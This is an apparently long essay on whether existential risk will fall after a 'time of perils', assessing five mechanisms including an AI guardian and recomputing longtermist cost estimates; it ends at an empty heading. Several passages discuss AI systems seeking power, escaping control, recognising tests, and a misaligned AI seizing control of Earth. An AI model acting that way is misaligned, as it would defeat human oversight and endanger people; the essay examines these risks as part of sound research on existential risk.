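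Advanced AI could compress many decades of discovery into a few years. If the number of dangerous technologies is fixed, discovering them sooner needn't increase the total risk, but haste could make each one more dangerous. That seems a real possibility, since Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to meet its new challenges much faster than human institutions are designed to. If eight technologies each carried a 10% risk of extinction instead of 5%, humanity's chance of surviving them all would drop from 66% to 43%. An AI guardian would help only with the dangers that came after it, and the same burst of progress might produce new weapons first.

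The power to act as guardian may also remain divided. MacAskill instead expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because AI that improves AI would accelerate progress and turn a small lead into a decisive one. But rivals who expected this would have a motive to cut corners on safety, or to attack before they lost the ability to defend themselves. The period before one power dominates could therefore be more dangerous than a stable balance of power.

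Suppose nobody wins, and ten powers each have their own AI guardian. If each guardian has a 0.01% chance per century of a failure that kills everyone, the total risk is about 0.1% per century, ten times the level in the standard example. Competition might also change the guardians. In a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of MacAskill's essay, a reader asked whether institutions with conflicting values would be subject to natural selection, with no fixed result.

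A treaty enforced by AI would be the best answer to this objection. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rivals could design an AI to pursue the few aims they share and give it the means to enforce their compromise. Preventing extinction is an obvious candidate. However, the rivals would have to trust their inspection methods before giving up control of their armies, and they might need the treaty most before those methods were ready.

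### Whether safety would be stable

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four ways humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI did arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had such a reason.

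Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four successive layers of protection. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones fail, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%, so humanity has almost a 94% chance of surviving. Bernard's multiplication used the same 50% but produced a tiny chance of success, because it requires every premise to be true, while here only one layer has to hold.

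But humanity could survive AI without being protected by it. The first two cases account for 75 of the 94 percentage points, and in both, extremely powerful AI never appears, so the other risks remain. In the third, AI might be indifferent to people and do nothing to help them. On these figures, the chance that humanity ends up with an AI that protects it is at most 19%.

Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that some of these kinds of safety would last. Every method of oversight depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. Suppose developers release a new generation of AI every year, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping control and destroying humanity. That comes to about 1% a century, high enough to defeat the astronomical value thesis. To keep the risk at 0.01% a century, the chance per generation would have to be one in a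 million.

A natural reply is that better AI will also make AI safer. If the first generation carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half as much as the one before, the total risk would stay below 2%. The three philosophers accept that AI may help, but they expect the risk to rise and fall, because new capabilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. They think enough of these episodes would eventually be fatal. They also think that success would encourage risk-taking, since developers would respond to perfectly safe systems today by building more powerful ones.

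This is a strong objection to relying on a series of companies that each try to control their own latest model. It has less force against a singleton, which could forbid further development. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could agree on such a ban or keep it for a thousand years, because individual developers would always gain by breaking it. An AI that already controlled the world's police would not need each generation to agree again. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether development continues after the guardian takes over. If it does, the risk is likely to return. Stopping it could make safety last much longer, but people would have given up a great deal, including the chance to replace the guardian with something better.

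### When the fall in extinction risk is itself a catastrophe

The argument for stability doesn't require the guardian's goals to be good. *AGI and Lock-in* is about preserving almost any values, and a tyrant could use the same copies, resets and loyal machines as a democracy. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Without outside interference, such a regime might never end. It might not need to spy on its citizens, because it could design future people and machines to support it.

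A world dictator would have strong reasons to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and rival AI. Extinction risk might then fall to one in a million per century and stay there. But if the regime permanently prevented humanity from achieving most of what it could have, its creation would be an existential catastrophe. Extinction risk alone would not distinguish this world from a free and flourishing one.

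The risk of permanent tyranny is one of the risks of the dangerous period, so strictly it doesn't refute the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which concerns what happens if humanity gets through that period without an existential catastrophe. Suppose AI surveillance lowers this century's chance of extinction from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 10% to 15%. Total existential risk stays at 20%, even though humanity is more likely to survive. MacAskill notes that surveillance could tempt leaders because it would help them both to stop people from making biological weapons and to stay in power.

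A misaligned AI that took control could produce similar stability. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI runs the Earth and leaves people in a kind of wildlife refuge. They count humanity as surviving if it loses only political control, but not if people can no longer make meaningful choices. Under Bostrom's definition, whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on how much of humanity's potential the refuge allowed.

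The best way to reduce the danger of tyranny is probably to make as little as possible permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. It could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction and leave other questions open. This partly solves the problem with a human world authority, because future voters could change most laws but not abolish the ban.

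But a guardian with a narrow mandate to act only against listed weapons can't stop a danger that nobody thought to list. A mandate to act against anything it judges to be an existential threat would let it respond to such dangers, but a mistaken or corrupt guardian could use that broad power against peaceful opposition. Letting voters update the list would help if they act in time and nobody manipulates the vote. MacAskill also warns that an agreement to fix a few minimal moral norms could lead to more thorough lock-in later.

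### Testing the argument

Recent forecasts suggest that the necessary AI could arrive very soon, but tests of existing systems give little assurance that it would be aligned. According to MacAskill, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 in August 2025, and by late 2026 some forecasters expected it within a few years. As Cappelen and colleagues note, researchers have already seen some AI systems seek power, and the AI company DeepMind keeps a list of almost 100 alignment failures. Such failures are very different from taking over the world, but a guardian would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Some models also remark during tests that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* depend on tests that an AI can't reliably recognise.

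This argument does better on timing than any of the others. If a guardian took over within the century, the perilous period would last one century, and a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 200v at a post-peril risk of 0.01%. Even if AGI took until 2200, the argument would still pass on timing. But AI could arrive early without ending the danger early. A world with AGI but no reliable way to align it might be more dangerous than today's, and could stay that way until somebody solved alignment or humanity lost control.

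The possible fall in risk is also large, because a guardian would act on the dangers that make up most of Ord's total, including AI itself. But it would have to be extraordinarily thorough. Removing 99% of a 20% risk would leave 0.2% a century, and the 10% cut would then be worth only about 10v. The guardian would also have to protect people as well as its own machinery. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI institution could survive the loss of sunlight by using nuclear power, and that no biological disease could infect it. Neither advantage would save humans from famine or plague. A capable guardian could probably grow food indoors and clean the air, but its makers would have to give it the goal of protecting people, and it would have to succeed even though people are much more fragile than it is.

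This argument differs most from the other four in offering a specific mechanism for keeping risk low over thousands of centuries. An institution with a 90% chance of lasting a million years would have about a 0.001% chance of collapse per century, a tenth of what the standard example allows. But advanced AI doesn't make an institution this durable by itself. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century: lock-in* considers a future in which AI transforms the world this century but nothing becomes permanent, leaving billions of years of unpredictable events. For risk to stay low, somebody would have to align an AGI, give it enough power to restrain everyone else, and choose goals worth keeping before it became too late to change them.

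## How the arguments combine, and what a small chance of the fall is worth

None of the five arguments shows on its own that risk will fall soon enough, far enough and for long enough. Several together might, and even a modest chance of a deep fall could make reducing risk today very valuable. The table compares the arguments, assuming that risk starts at 20% a century.

| Argument | How soon | How far | For how long |
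|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | Perhaps two or three centuries, if states create a strong world authority | Probably to between 0.5% and 1% | As long as the authority lasts |
| Wealth | Could start within decades, but takes many centuries to finish | To 0.01% or lower, if countries act together and sacrifice can always buy safety | Indefinitely, though the fall stops if growth stops |
| Protective technology | Decades, for defences against pathogens | To about 16%, unless something else deals with AI | As long as people maintain the defences and enforce the bans |
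| Space settlement | Two or three centuries for Mars, millennia for other stars without advanced AI | To between 12% and 16%, if misaligned AI can reach every settlement | Perhaps millions of years, if no disaster can spread to every world |
| Advanced AI | Possibly this century | To 0.01% or lower, if the AI is aligned and guards people against everything else | Perhaps millions of years, if its goals and its control both last |

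Only wealth and advanced AI could plausibly bring risk down to 0.01% by themselves, and both need a great deal to go right.

All five arguments depend on political choices. In the simulation of the argument from wealth, humanity's chance of permanent survival drops from 65% to about 2% if twenty countries each pursue only their own interests. Somebody has to pay for clean air in poor countries as well as rich ones, and somebody has to stop settlers from turning asteroids into weapons. Rivals racing to build AI have to slow down long enough to align it. Anyone who doubts that states will cooperate should therefore lower their confidence in all five arguments at once.

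Each argument also assumes that no unforeseen danger will get through. Suppose humanity solves every known problem within two centuries, but unforeseen dangers still carry a risk of 0.1% a century, a thirtieth of Ord's estimate of that risk for the next hundred years. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth at most 16v, whichever argument is right. Some of the mechanisms protect against unforeseen dangers better than others. Distance protects settlers from any danger that can't cross it, and a filter stops undiscovered viruses, but a ban covers only what it lists.

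### Alternatives, partial measures and prerequisites

Where any one mechanism would be enough, having several arguments raises the chance of a fall. If each of the five arguments has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. By contrast, Bernard's calculation for the AI argument gave a tiny probability because all 18 premises had to be true.

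However, it is unrealistic to treat the mechanisms as independent, because they need states to cooperate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that states cooperate well enough. If they do, each mechanism has a 50% chance of success, and if they don't, all five fail. Each mechanism still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 19%. If there is also a 50% chance that some unforeseen danger makes all five fail, the chance that at least one succeeds drops below 10%.

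Even this overstates the case for protective technology and settlement, which would leave most of the risk from AI in place. If the risk is divided in Ord's proportions, 20% a century consists of about 12 percentage points from AI, 4 from engineered pathogens and 4 from everything else. Humanity would have to nearly eliminate all three to reach 0.01%. If it has an independent 50% chance of doing so for each, its chance of doing so for all three is 12.5%.

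Partial measures achieve more when they act on the same danger one after another. If a world authority divides risk by twenty, defences stop nine-tenths of the disasters that still happen, and some settlement survives nine-tenths of the rest, risk is divided by 2,000, which is what a fall from 20% to 0.01% requires. *High risk, low reward* allows that the civilisational virtues might combine in this way to end the time of perils, but points out that nobody has made the argument in detail. The combined reduction is also much smaller if some danger can bypass all the barriers. If just 1% of the original risk does so, the total stays above 0.2% a century, and the 10% cut is worth less than 8v instead of 160v.

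Some mechanisms are prerequisites for others. Reaching other stars within a few centuries probably requires advanced AI, so interstellar settlement is a poor fallback if AI goes wrong. If settlers leave only after an aligned AI has made humanity safe, their departure doesn't raise the probability of a fall in risk, though it might make the safety last longer. Installing an AI guardian requires a treaty or a dominant power.

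A few of the mechanisms conflict. A world authority reduces risk by uniting humanity, while settlement does so by keeping people apart. A ban strict enough to prevent dangerous AI would also delay an AI guardian.

### A 50% chance of safety

Shulman (2022) gave his seven reasons for expecting safety in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, a reply to an EA Forum post which argued that longtermists should discount the future because humanity may go extinct. He also pointed out that we can expect a very long future without being sure of reaching safety. If the chance of reaching it is above 50%, civilisation's life expectancy is almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain. The post's argument therefore requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state, which Shulman finds quite implausible.

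At Shulman's post-peril risk of one in a million per century, a safe civilisation can expect to last about a million centuries. A 50% chance of reaching safety reduces the expected duration to half a million centuries, and a 1% chance still leaves 10,000 centuries, or a million years. But 50% is a high figure for a pessimist. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, so an overall chance of 50% requires 78% confidence that the survivors would be safe.

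The time of perils model shows what smaller credences are worth. Suppose risk is 20% a century now. With credence c it falls to a low level after two centuries, and otherwise it stays at 20% forever. If risk never falls, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v, so the cut's expected value is

c × (its value if risk falls) + (1 − c) × 0.1v.

If risk falls to 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160v. A 1% credence in that fall then contributes 1.6v, and the total is about 1.7v. If risk falls to one in a million per century, the cut is worth 16,000v, and a 1% credence gives about 160v.

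| Credence in the fall | Fall to 1% | Fall to 0.1% | Fall to 0.01% | Fall to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9v | 8.1v | 80v | 8,000v |
| 10% | 0.3v | 1.7v | 16v | 1,600v |
| 1% | 0.1v | 0.3v | 1.7v | 160v |
| 0.1% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.3v | 16v |
| 0.001% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.3v |

So a small credence in the fall can be worth a lot, but only if the fall is very deep. A fall to one in a million is a much stronger claim than a fall to 0.01%, so the same person shouldn't use the same row for every column. If someone gives 9% to a fall to 0.01% and 1% to a fall to one in a million, the cut is worth about 175v, and more than 90% of that comes from the deeper fall.

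### Why the lowest rate dominates

Shulman and Rendall both draw on a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about how to value distant benefits when nobody knows the right interest rate. Economists multiply a benefit t years away by a discount factor, which is e^(−rt) if the yearly rate is a constant r. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers several scenarios, each with its own probability p and long-run rate r, and argues for averaging the factors instead of the rates. With constant rates, the average factor is

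A(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

As t grows, the terms with higher rates become negligible compared with the term with the lowest rate, which then determines how quickly A(t) declines. In the distant future, A(t) is therefore smaller than it would be if the lowest rate were certain, but only by a fixed proportion equal to the total probability of the higher rates.

For extinction risk, the discount factor is the chance of surviving t years. Rendall works out what this implies in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The paper followed *Space settlement and the time of perils* and criticises Thorstad's case more broadly. At Stern's risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which Rendall finds much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern overestimated the risk at least tenfold. At a tenth of Stern's figure, 0.01% a year, the chance of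 lasting 10,000 years is about 37%.

Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%. That corresponds to a constant risk of 0.017% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Averaging the two rates first would give a risk of 0.055% a year and a 0.4% chance of lasting that long.

Economists have argued for years over Weitzman's result. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, objects that it depends on the arbitrary assumption that one should invest in any project with a positive expected net present value. Measuring the project's value at a future date instead makes the effective discount rate rise over time towards the highest possible one. Gollier nevertheless finds Weitzman's claim qualitatively correct in a fuller model with a risk-averse investor. This dispute doesn't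 affect the result's application to extinction, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances across the scenarios.

### Uncertainty about the level and uncertainty about the fall

A longer expected future doesn't by itself make a given percentage cut in risk more valuable. Stern's and Ng's rates are both constant, so a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v under either. Rendall argues that a lower rate would greatly increase the value of addressing any particular risk. That is true if the size of that risk is known and only the total is uncertain. For example, removing a 0.1% risk this century is worth about 0.01v at Stern's rate and 0.1v at Ng's.

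Pessimists can't take much comfort from a low constant rate anyway, since they believe that risk is high today. Consider someone who starts with equal credence in three possibilities:

- Risk is always 0.01% a century.
- Risk is always 20% a century.
- Risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards.

This person then finds evidence that is a hundred times more likely if today's risk is 20% than if it is 0.01%. Credence in a constant low risk drops from a third to about 0.5%, while credence in a permanent 20% risk and credence in a fall both rise to just under 50%. Further evidence about today's risk can't favor either of these two hypotheses over the other, because both put it at 20%. Only evidence about future risk can, which is why Thorstad presses pessimists on whether future technology will be even more dangerous.

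Weitzman's example includes a period when the discount rate is known. That rate applies in full until the period ends, and the lowest possible rate takes over only gradually afterwards. Similarly, two centuries at 20% existential risk per century reduce the chance of reaching any later century by 36%, and ten reduce it by 89%, however safe the world might become afterwards.

The uncertainty also has to be about something lasting. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper that uses two centuries of American interest rates, derives lower rates for the distant future when the uncertain rate is "persistent", or highly correlated over time. If one coin toss decides whether risk will be 0.01% or 20% in every later century, humanity has about a 50% chance of surviving the next fifty centuries. With a fresh toss each century, the risk is effectively 10% every time, and the chance drops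 to about 0.5%. Thorstad's worry that danger will keep flaring up corresponds to the case of repeated tosses, so Weitzman's result does not resolve it.

Rendall's best reason for expecting something closer to a one-time risk is that superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, dangerous only while it is being introduced, and may even be impossible. If there is a 50% chance that it is possible and a 40% chance that it would then destroy humanity, the risk is 20%, but it doesn't recur every century.

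Such a danger also weakens the test of timing. A contributor to the EA Forum compared it to raising a sail on a boat, with a 50% chance that somebody falls overboard during the attempt and almost no danger before or after. If there is a one-in-three chance of an attempt this century, this century's risk is about 17%. A long wait for the attempt does little harm, because there is almost no danger in the meantime. If risk after a successful attempt is 0.01% a century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 167v, even though nobody can name a date by which the danger will be over. The comparison fails if each new generation of AI brings another risk of this kind.

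Rendall adds up the chances that an AI guardian, space settlement or something unforeseen might secure humanity's survival, and suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will. On the model's figures for a fall to 0.01%, that makes the 10% cut worth between 8v and 16v. A commenter asked why the credence shouldn't be 0.5%, or 50%. The cut would be worth about 0.9v at 0.5% and about 80v at 50%. Rendall replied that the figure was a subjective judgement, but expressed some confidence that 0.5% would be too low.

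### Chappell's reply to Thorstad

Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, thinks Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow even if the hypothesis is probably false. Someone who is 99% confident in a low-stakes model still has to count the other 1%, and if the stakes there are extremely high, the expected stakes are high too. Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in an early version of the argument and the case for it "inconclusive" in a later one. Chappell thinks neither claim is enough, because ruling out high stakes requires showing that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

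Chappell is right about the logic. Thorstad had accepted much of it in 2022, when he conceded on the Forum that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis gives reducing risk astronomical value on many assumptions. Those assumptions must include growth in value or an extremely deep fall in risk. If every century is worth the same amount, v, a one-in-a-million credence in a fall to 0.01% adds only 0.00016v to the value of the 10% cut.

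Chappell's argument builds on a point by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg that when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be far larger. The same point applies to the hypothesis, since it predicts tiny risks. Suppose somebody expects a post-peril risk of one in a million per century, but there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed and the true risk is 1% per century. The average risk in the first safe century is then about 0.01%, a hundred times what they expected. But the value of the 10% cut drops by only about 1%, from 16,000v to 15,840v, because the reasoning is either sound for all later centuries or flawed for all of them.

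One commenter on Chappell's post objected that giving a 10% chance to an immensely long future is also overconfident, because it implies that if humanity survives to some distant century, its risk in that century will be minute. The commenter later withdrew the objection after noticing that the expected future is infinite even if the risk in the nth century falls only in proportion to 1/n, which is not a rash estimate after n centuries of survival.

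The commenter may have given up too easily. Suppose the risk in the nth century is 1/(n + 4), so that it starts at 20%. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 4/(n + 4), and the expected number of centuries grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Over the next billion years, humanity could expect to survive only about 58 centuries, and the 10% cut would be worth about 1.5v. If the nth century were worth nv, the same cut would be worth about a million v. Assuming a slow decline in risk thus avoids overconfidence, but nearly all of the cut's large value then comes from assuming that later centuries are worth more.

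### Thorstad's answers

Thorstad replied in December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The "gambit" is to give a doubtful claim a modest probability without offering much new evidence for it, and then rely on the size of the stakes to make the claim important. Thorstad points out that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. One example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. Thorstad would give that a probability below 10^(−100). So many detailed stories about the future exclude one another that most of them must have very low probabilities.

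The version of the hypothesis that matters most combines several strong claims about how high risk is today, when it will fall, how far, and how long it will stay low. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that the probability of all these claims being true is as high as 1%, or even 10^(−15).

It is fair to demand reasons, but the carols are a poor comparison. They are one very specific outcome, whereas risk could fall in many different ways. As one commenter noted, people also want to avoid extinction and are likely to work to prevent it, while hardly anybody wants the carols. The five arguments have gaps, but they describe things people could do to become safer. They seem enough to put the probability of a fall to 0.01% well above one in a million, though they can't settle whether that probability should be 1% or 20%.

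Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration, and that the post explained how expected value works and did not try to persuade anyone who considers the hypothesis's probability negligible. So they disagree more about the starting probability than about the logic. Another commenter once tried to settle that kind of disagreement with a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if, within ten years, he came to think the hypothesis more likely than not, and would win $1 otherwise. Someone else objected that a change of mind might reflect culture more than evidence.

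Thorstad's other answer is that moderate discounts multiply, a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes". If risk is certain to fall to one in a million, the 10% cut is worth 16,000v. A 10% credence in the fall reduces that to 1,600v. Perhaps there is only a 10% chance that preventing a catastrophe now would secure the long future instead of briefly postponing the end, which leaves 160v. Two more discounts of the same size, for doubts about the value of the future and about the moral theory, leave 1.6v. If risk would fall only to 0.01%, the cut is worth 160v before any discounts, and two are enough to reduce it to 1.6v.

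The discount for postponement comes from a Forum commenter's extreme case. If an action delays extinction by one second in a world of ten billion people, it adds just 317 years of human life in total. Chappell replied that other averted catastrophes would be followed by a very long future, and that these make the expected value high. Both can be right, in which case the discount is the share of averted catastrophes that would be followed by a very long future.

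Uncertainty about whether the future will be good requires a different calculation, because a bad future subtracts value. If survival has a 75% chance of leading to a good future and a 25% chance of leading to an equally bad one, its expected value is half what it would be if a good future were certain. Chappell allows for this by making an exception for cases where opposite stakes cancel out.

Multiplying discounts is legitimate only if they are made for separate reasons. Someone who already gives the fall a low credence because of unforeseen weapons can't discount for those weapons again. It is also unclear whether a 10% credence in a moral theory should be treated like a 10% chance of an ordinary event. Still, longtermists who answer every objection by dividing their estimate by ten will soon have little left if they start from 160v. They can make many more such concessions if they expect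 the value of later centuries to grow a billionfold.

### When the worry about fanaticism begins

Fanaticism, in decision theory, means letting tiny chances of vast value determine one's choices. A one-in-a-billion credence in a fall to a risk of 10^(−15) a century would make the 10% cut worth about 16,000v, as much as if a fall to one in a million were certain. A civilisation facing so little risk could expect to last far longer than the stars will shine, so physics probably rules this example out. But as long as credences shrink more slowly than the imagined value grows, the choice will depend mostly on the least likely scenario.

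Every way of avoiding this has a drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it always recommends giving up a guaranteed good, however great, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. A reckless theory may rank a one-in-a-trillion chance of an immensely long life, with immediate death otherwise, above a guaranteed hundred more years. On the alternative, which they call timidity, some payoffs are so good that no improvement could make up for even a slightly lower chance of getting them.

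A cruder solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad mentions three proposals: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 × 10^(−16) from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The threshold applies to the chance that the action secures the long future, which is smaller than the credence in the fall. The 10% cut raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points. Humanity must then survive the second century, and risk must fall, so the chance of securing the long future is 0.016 times the credence. At a credence of 1%, that is 1 in 6,250, well above all three thresholds.

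However, a 10% cut in all existential risk would be an enormous achievement, and real actions reduce risk by less. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. The table shows the lowest credence in a fall at which each action still meets the threshold.

| Ignore probabilities below | Lowest credence for the 10% cut | Lowest credence for the $1 billion |
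|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,600 | None is high enough |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 × 10^(−16) | 1 in 32 trillion | 1 in 16 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill argue that acting on such chances needn't be fanatical, since it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bike ride, which guards against a one-in-a-million risk of death. At a 1% credence in the fall, the $1 billion has about a 1 in 12 million chance of securing the long future, which is too small for the helmet comparison to justify. The comparison still supports the 10% cut, even at a credence of 1 in 10,000. Much therefore depends on whether donors should judge their own contribution or the whole effort they are joining. Thorstad grants that longtermist efforts taken together may have a chance of success above a threshold as low as Monton's, but thinks repeated doubts about the facts and the ethics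 could bring that chance below it.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. Evidence is often too imprecise to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and it can then be reasonable to round that probability down to zero. The evidence about the time of perils can perhaps distinguish a 10% chance of a deep fall from a one-in-a-thousand chance, but it can hardly distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. Yet for a fall to one in ten million per century, a one-in-a-million chance adds 0.16v to the value of the 10% cut, while a one-in-a-billion chance adds a thousandth of that.

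## What follows for longtermism

Longtermists often use extinction as their main example of why the far future matters most, so their case could be much weaker if existential risk never falls. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a precise version of the view, axiological strong longtermism. It makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money. The first is that every option that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

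### Where the argument assumes low risk

Greaves and MacAskill compare other projects with bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A project can beat that through its effects on the far future only if those effects don't fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that would last an extremely long time once the world was in them. Extinction is plainly one, but their argument works only if survival is another, and they describe humanity's "expected persistence" as "vast". For anyone who thinks risk is high today, this amounts to assuming the Time of Perils Hypothesis.

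They consider the possibility of a short future, but argue that even a 50% chance of no future people would only halve the expected number. This holds for a danger humanity faces once, but not for a high risk that recurs every century.

The main estimate in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is 10^24 future people, most of them in space or in digital form. The paper also tests its argument on a lower figure of 10^14, which is ten billion people a century for a million years. With the same population per century, a constant risk of 0.01% a century would give almost the same number, while a constant risk of 20% would give only about 40 billion people after this century.

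The table combines four scenarios for how risk changes over time with Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what money can achieve. They put this century's extinction risk from pandemics at 1 in 22,000, and think $250 billion spent on health systems would remove at least 1% of it. The AI column uses their estimate that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The whole table assumes a population of ten billion people per century.

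| Course of risk | Future lives per $100 spent on pandemics | Future lives per $100 spent on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a century forever | 0.000008 | 0.04 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 0.0016 | 8 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 0.016 | 80 |
| 20% for two centuries, then one in a million | 1.6 | 8,000 |

If existential risk never falls, spending to reduce AI risk does less than twice as much good in the far future as bednets do now, and spending to prevent pandemics does about 1/3,000 as much. Neither result supports the claim that the far future matters much more than the present. If risk falls to 0.01%, AI spending does about 3,200 times as much good as bednets, though pandemic spending still does slightly less good than bednets.

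Strong longtermism could hold without a fall in risk if the population rose suddenly. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that Earth could support 10^14 digital lives a century. If that many existed from the next century onwards, strong longtermism would hold even with a permanent risk of 20%.

### Thorstad's four consequences

Consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences, is already criticized as too demanding because it seems to require people to give away much of their savings to the poor. Longtermism makes this complaint more serious, since consequentialists might have to neglect poverty and racial injustice for the sake of people who don't yet exist. *High risk, low reward* argues that they wouldn't have to do this if existential risk is high and stays high, because preventing extinction would be worth less, and so would saving money for later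 generations who may never live to spend it. The original complaint would remain, because consequentialists could still have to give just as much to the poor.

The consequence for longtermism is that one popular argument for it fails, but that doesn't make the view false. Thorstad describes a wider dilemma, in which longtermists who are optimistic about the future have trouble finding ways to improve it, while those who are pessimistic have less reason to preserve it. A common form of pessimism is the belief that existential risk is high. High risk also lowers the value of other long-term projects, since nobody knows how long their benefits will last.

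High risk also gives critics of longtermism a less controversial reason to discount the future. Some rely on pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later, which many philosophers find hard to justify. At a risk of 20% a century, a benefit a thousand years away is worth only 11% as much as the same benefit today, because humanity may not be there to enjoy it. A benefit ten thousand years away is worth about one five-billionth as much. But risk can't replace pure time preference over shorter periods. A benefit a century away keeps 80% of its value at this level of risk, but only about 5% at a discount rate of 3% a year, which is well within the range economists use for climate damage.

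Finally, reducing existential risk may matter less than many pessimists suppose, partly because of their own pessimism. Thorstad doesn't conclude that the world spends enough on reducing it. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream, and Thorstad allows that some projects may be cheap enough to be worth funding just for their benefits to people alive today.

### A published estimate recomputed

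*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) finds the same problem in published calculations. One of the three mistakes is confusing total risk with this century's risk. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives, lowering existential risk by one in 100 million would be worth at least 100 million lives. This holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century, and people today control little of the risk after their own century.

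Another mistake is to ignore the other dangers. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Under one of their three models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. For comparison, Thorstad uses a figure of about $100 for the best global health charities.

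Thorstad recalculated the cost with a total existential risk of 20% a century. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to a time of perils, with no limit on how long humanity could last.

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 |
| 20% risk forever, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| 20% risk forever, biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000–100,000 |
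| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1%, with the cut in this century only | $220–620 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01%, with the cut in this century only | $22–62 |

If risk never falls, the programme costs hundreds of times as much per year of life as the best health charities. If risk falls to 0.01%, the cost is close to the original estimate.

However, Thorstad's figures may be too unfavourable to a pessimist. In the model, biological extinction risk is at most about 1 in 7,000 a century, while Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. A pessimist whose 20% total relies partly on Ord's figure should use that figure here too. The cost is then about $150 per year of life even if risk never falls, close to the benchmark.

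The remaining mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Fertility in most rich countries is already too low to keep the population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman worldwide and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. At ten billion people a century, that is at most three centuries of life, so a fall in existential risk would add very little. The projection requires birth rates to stay low for many centuries. This may be easier to believe than a million years of safety, but it is a long time for a social trend to last.

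Faster settlement of space could reverse the decline, but this too depends on low risk. Thorstad examines Tarsney's model, in which people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending $1 million to reduce the risk of extinction in the next thousand years does more good than spending it on global health only if the long-run risk is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead took a thousand years to develop each new planet before moving on, the risk would have to be below about 0.15% a century.

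### Benefits to people now alive

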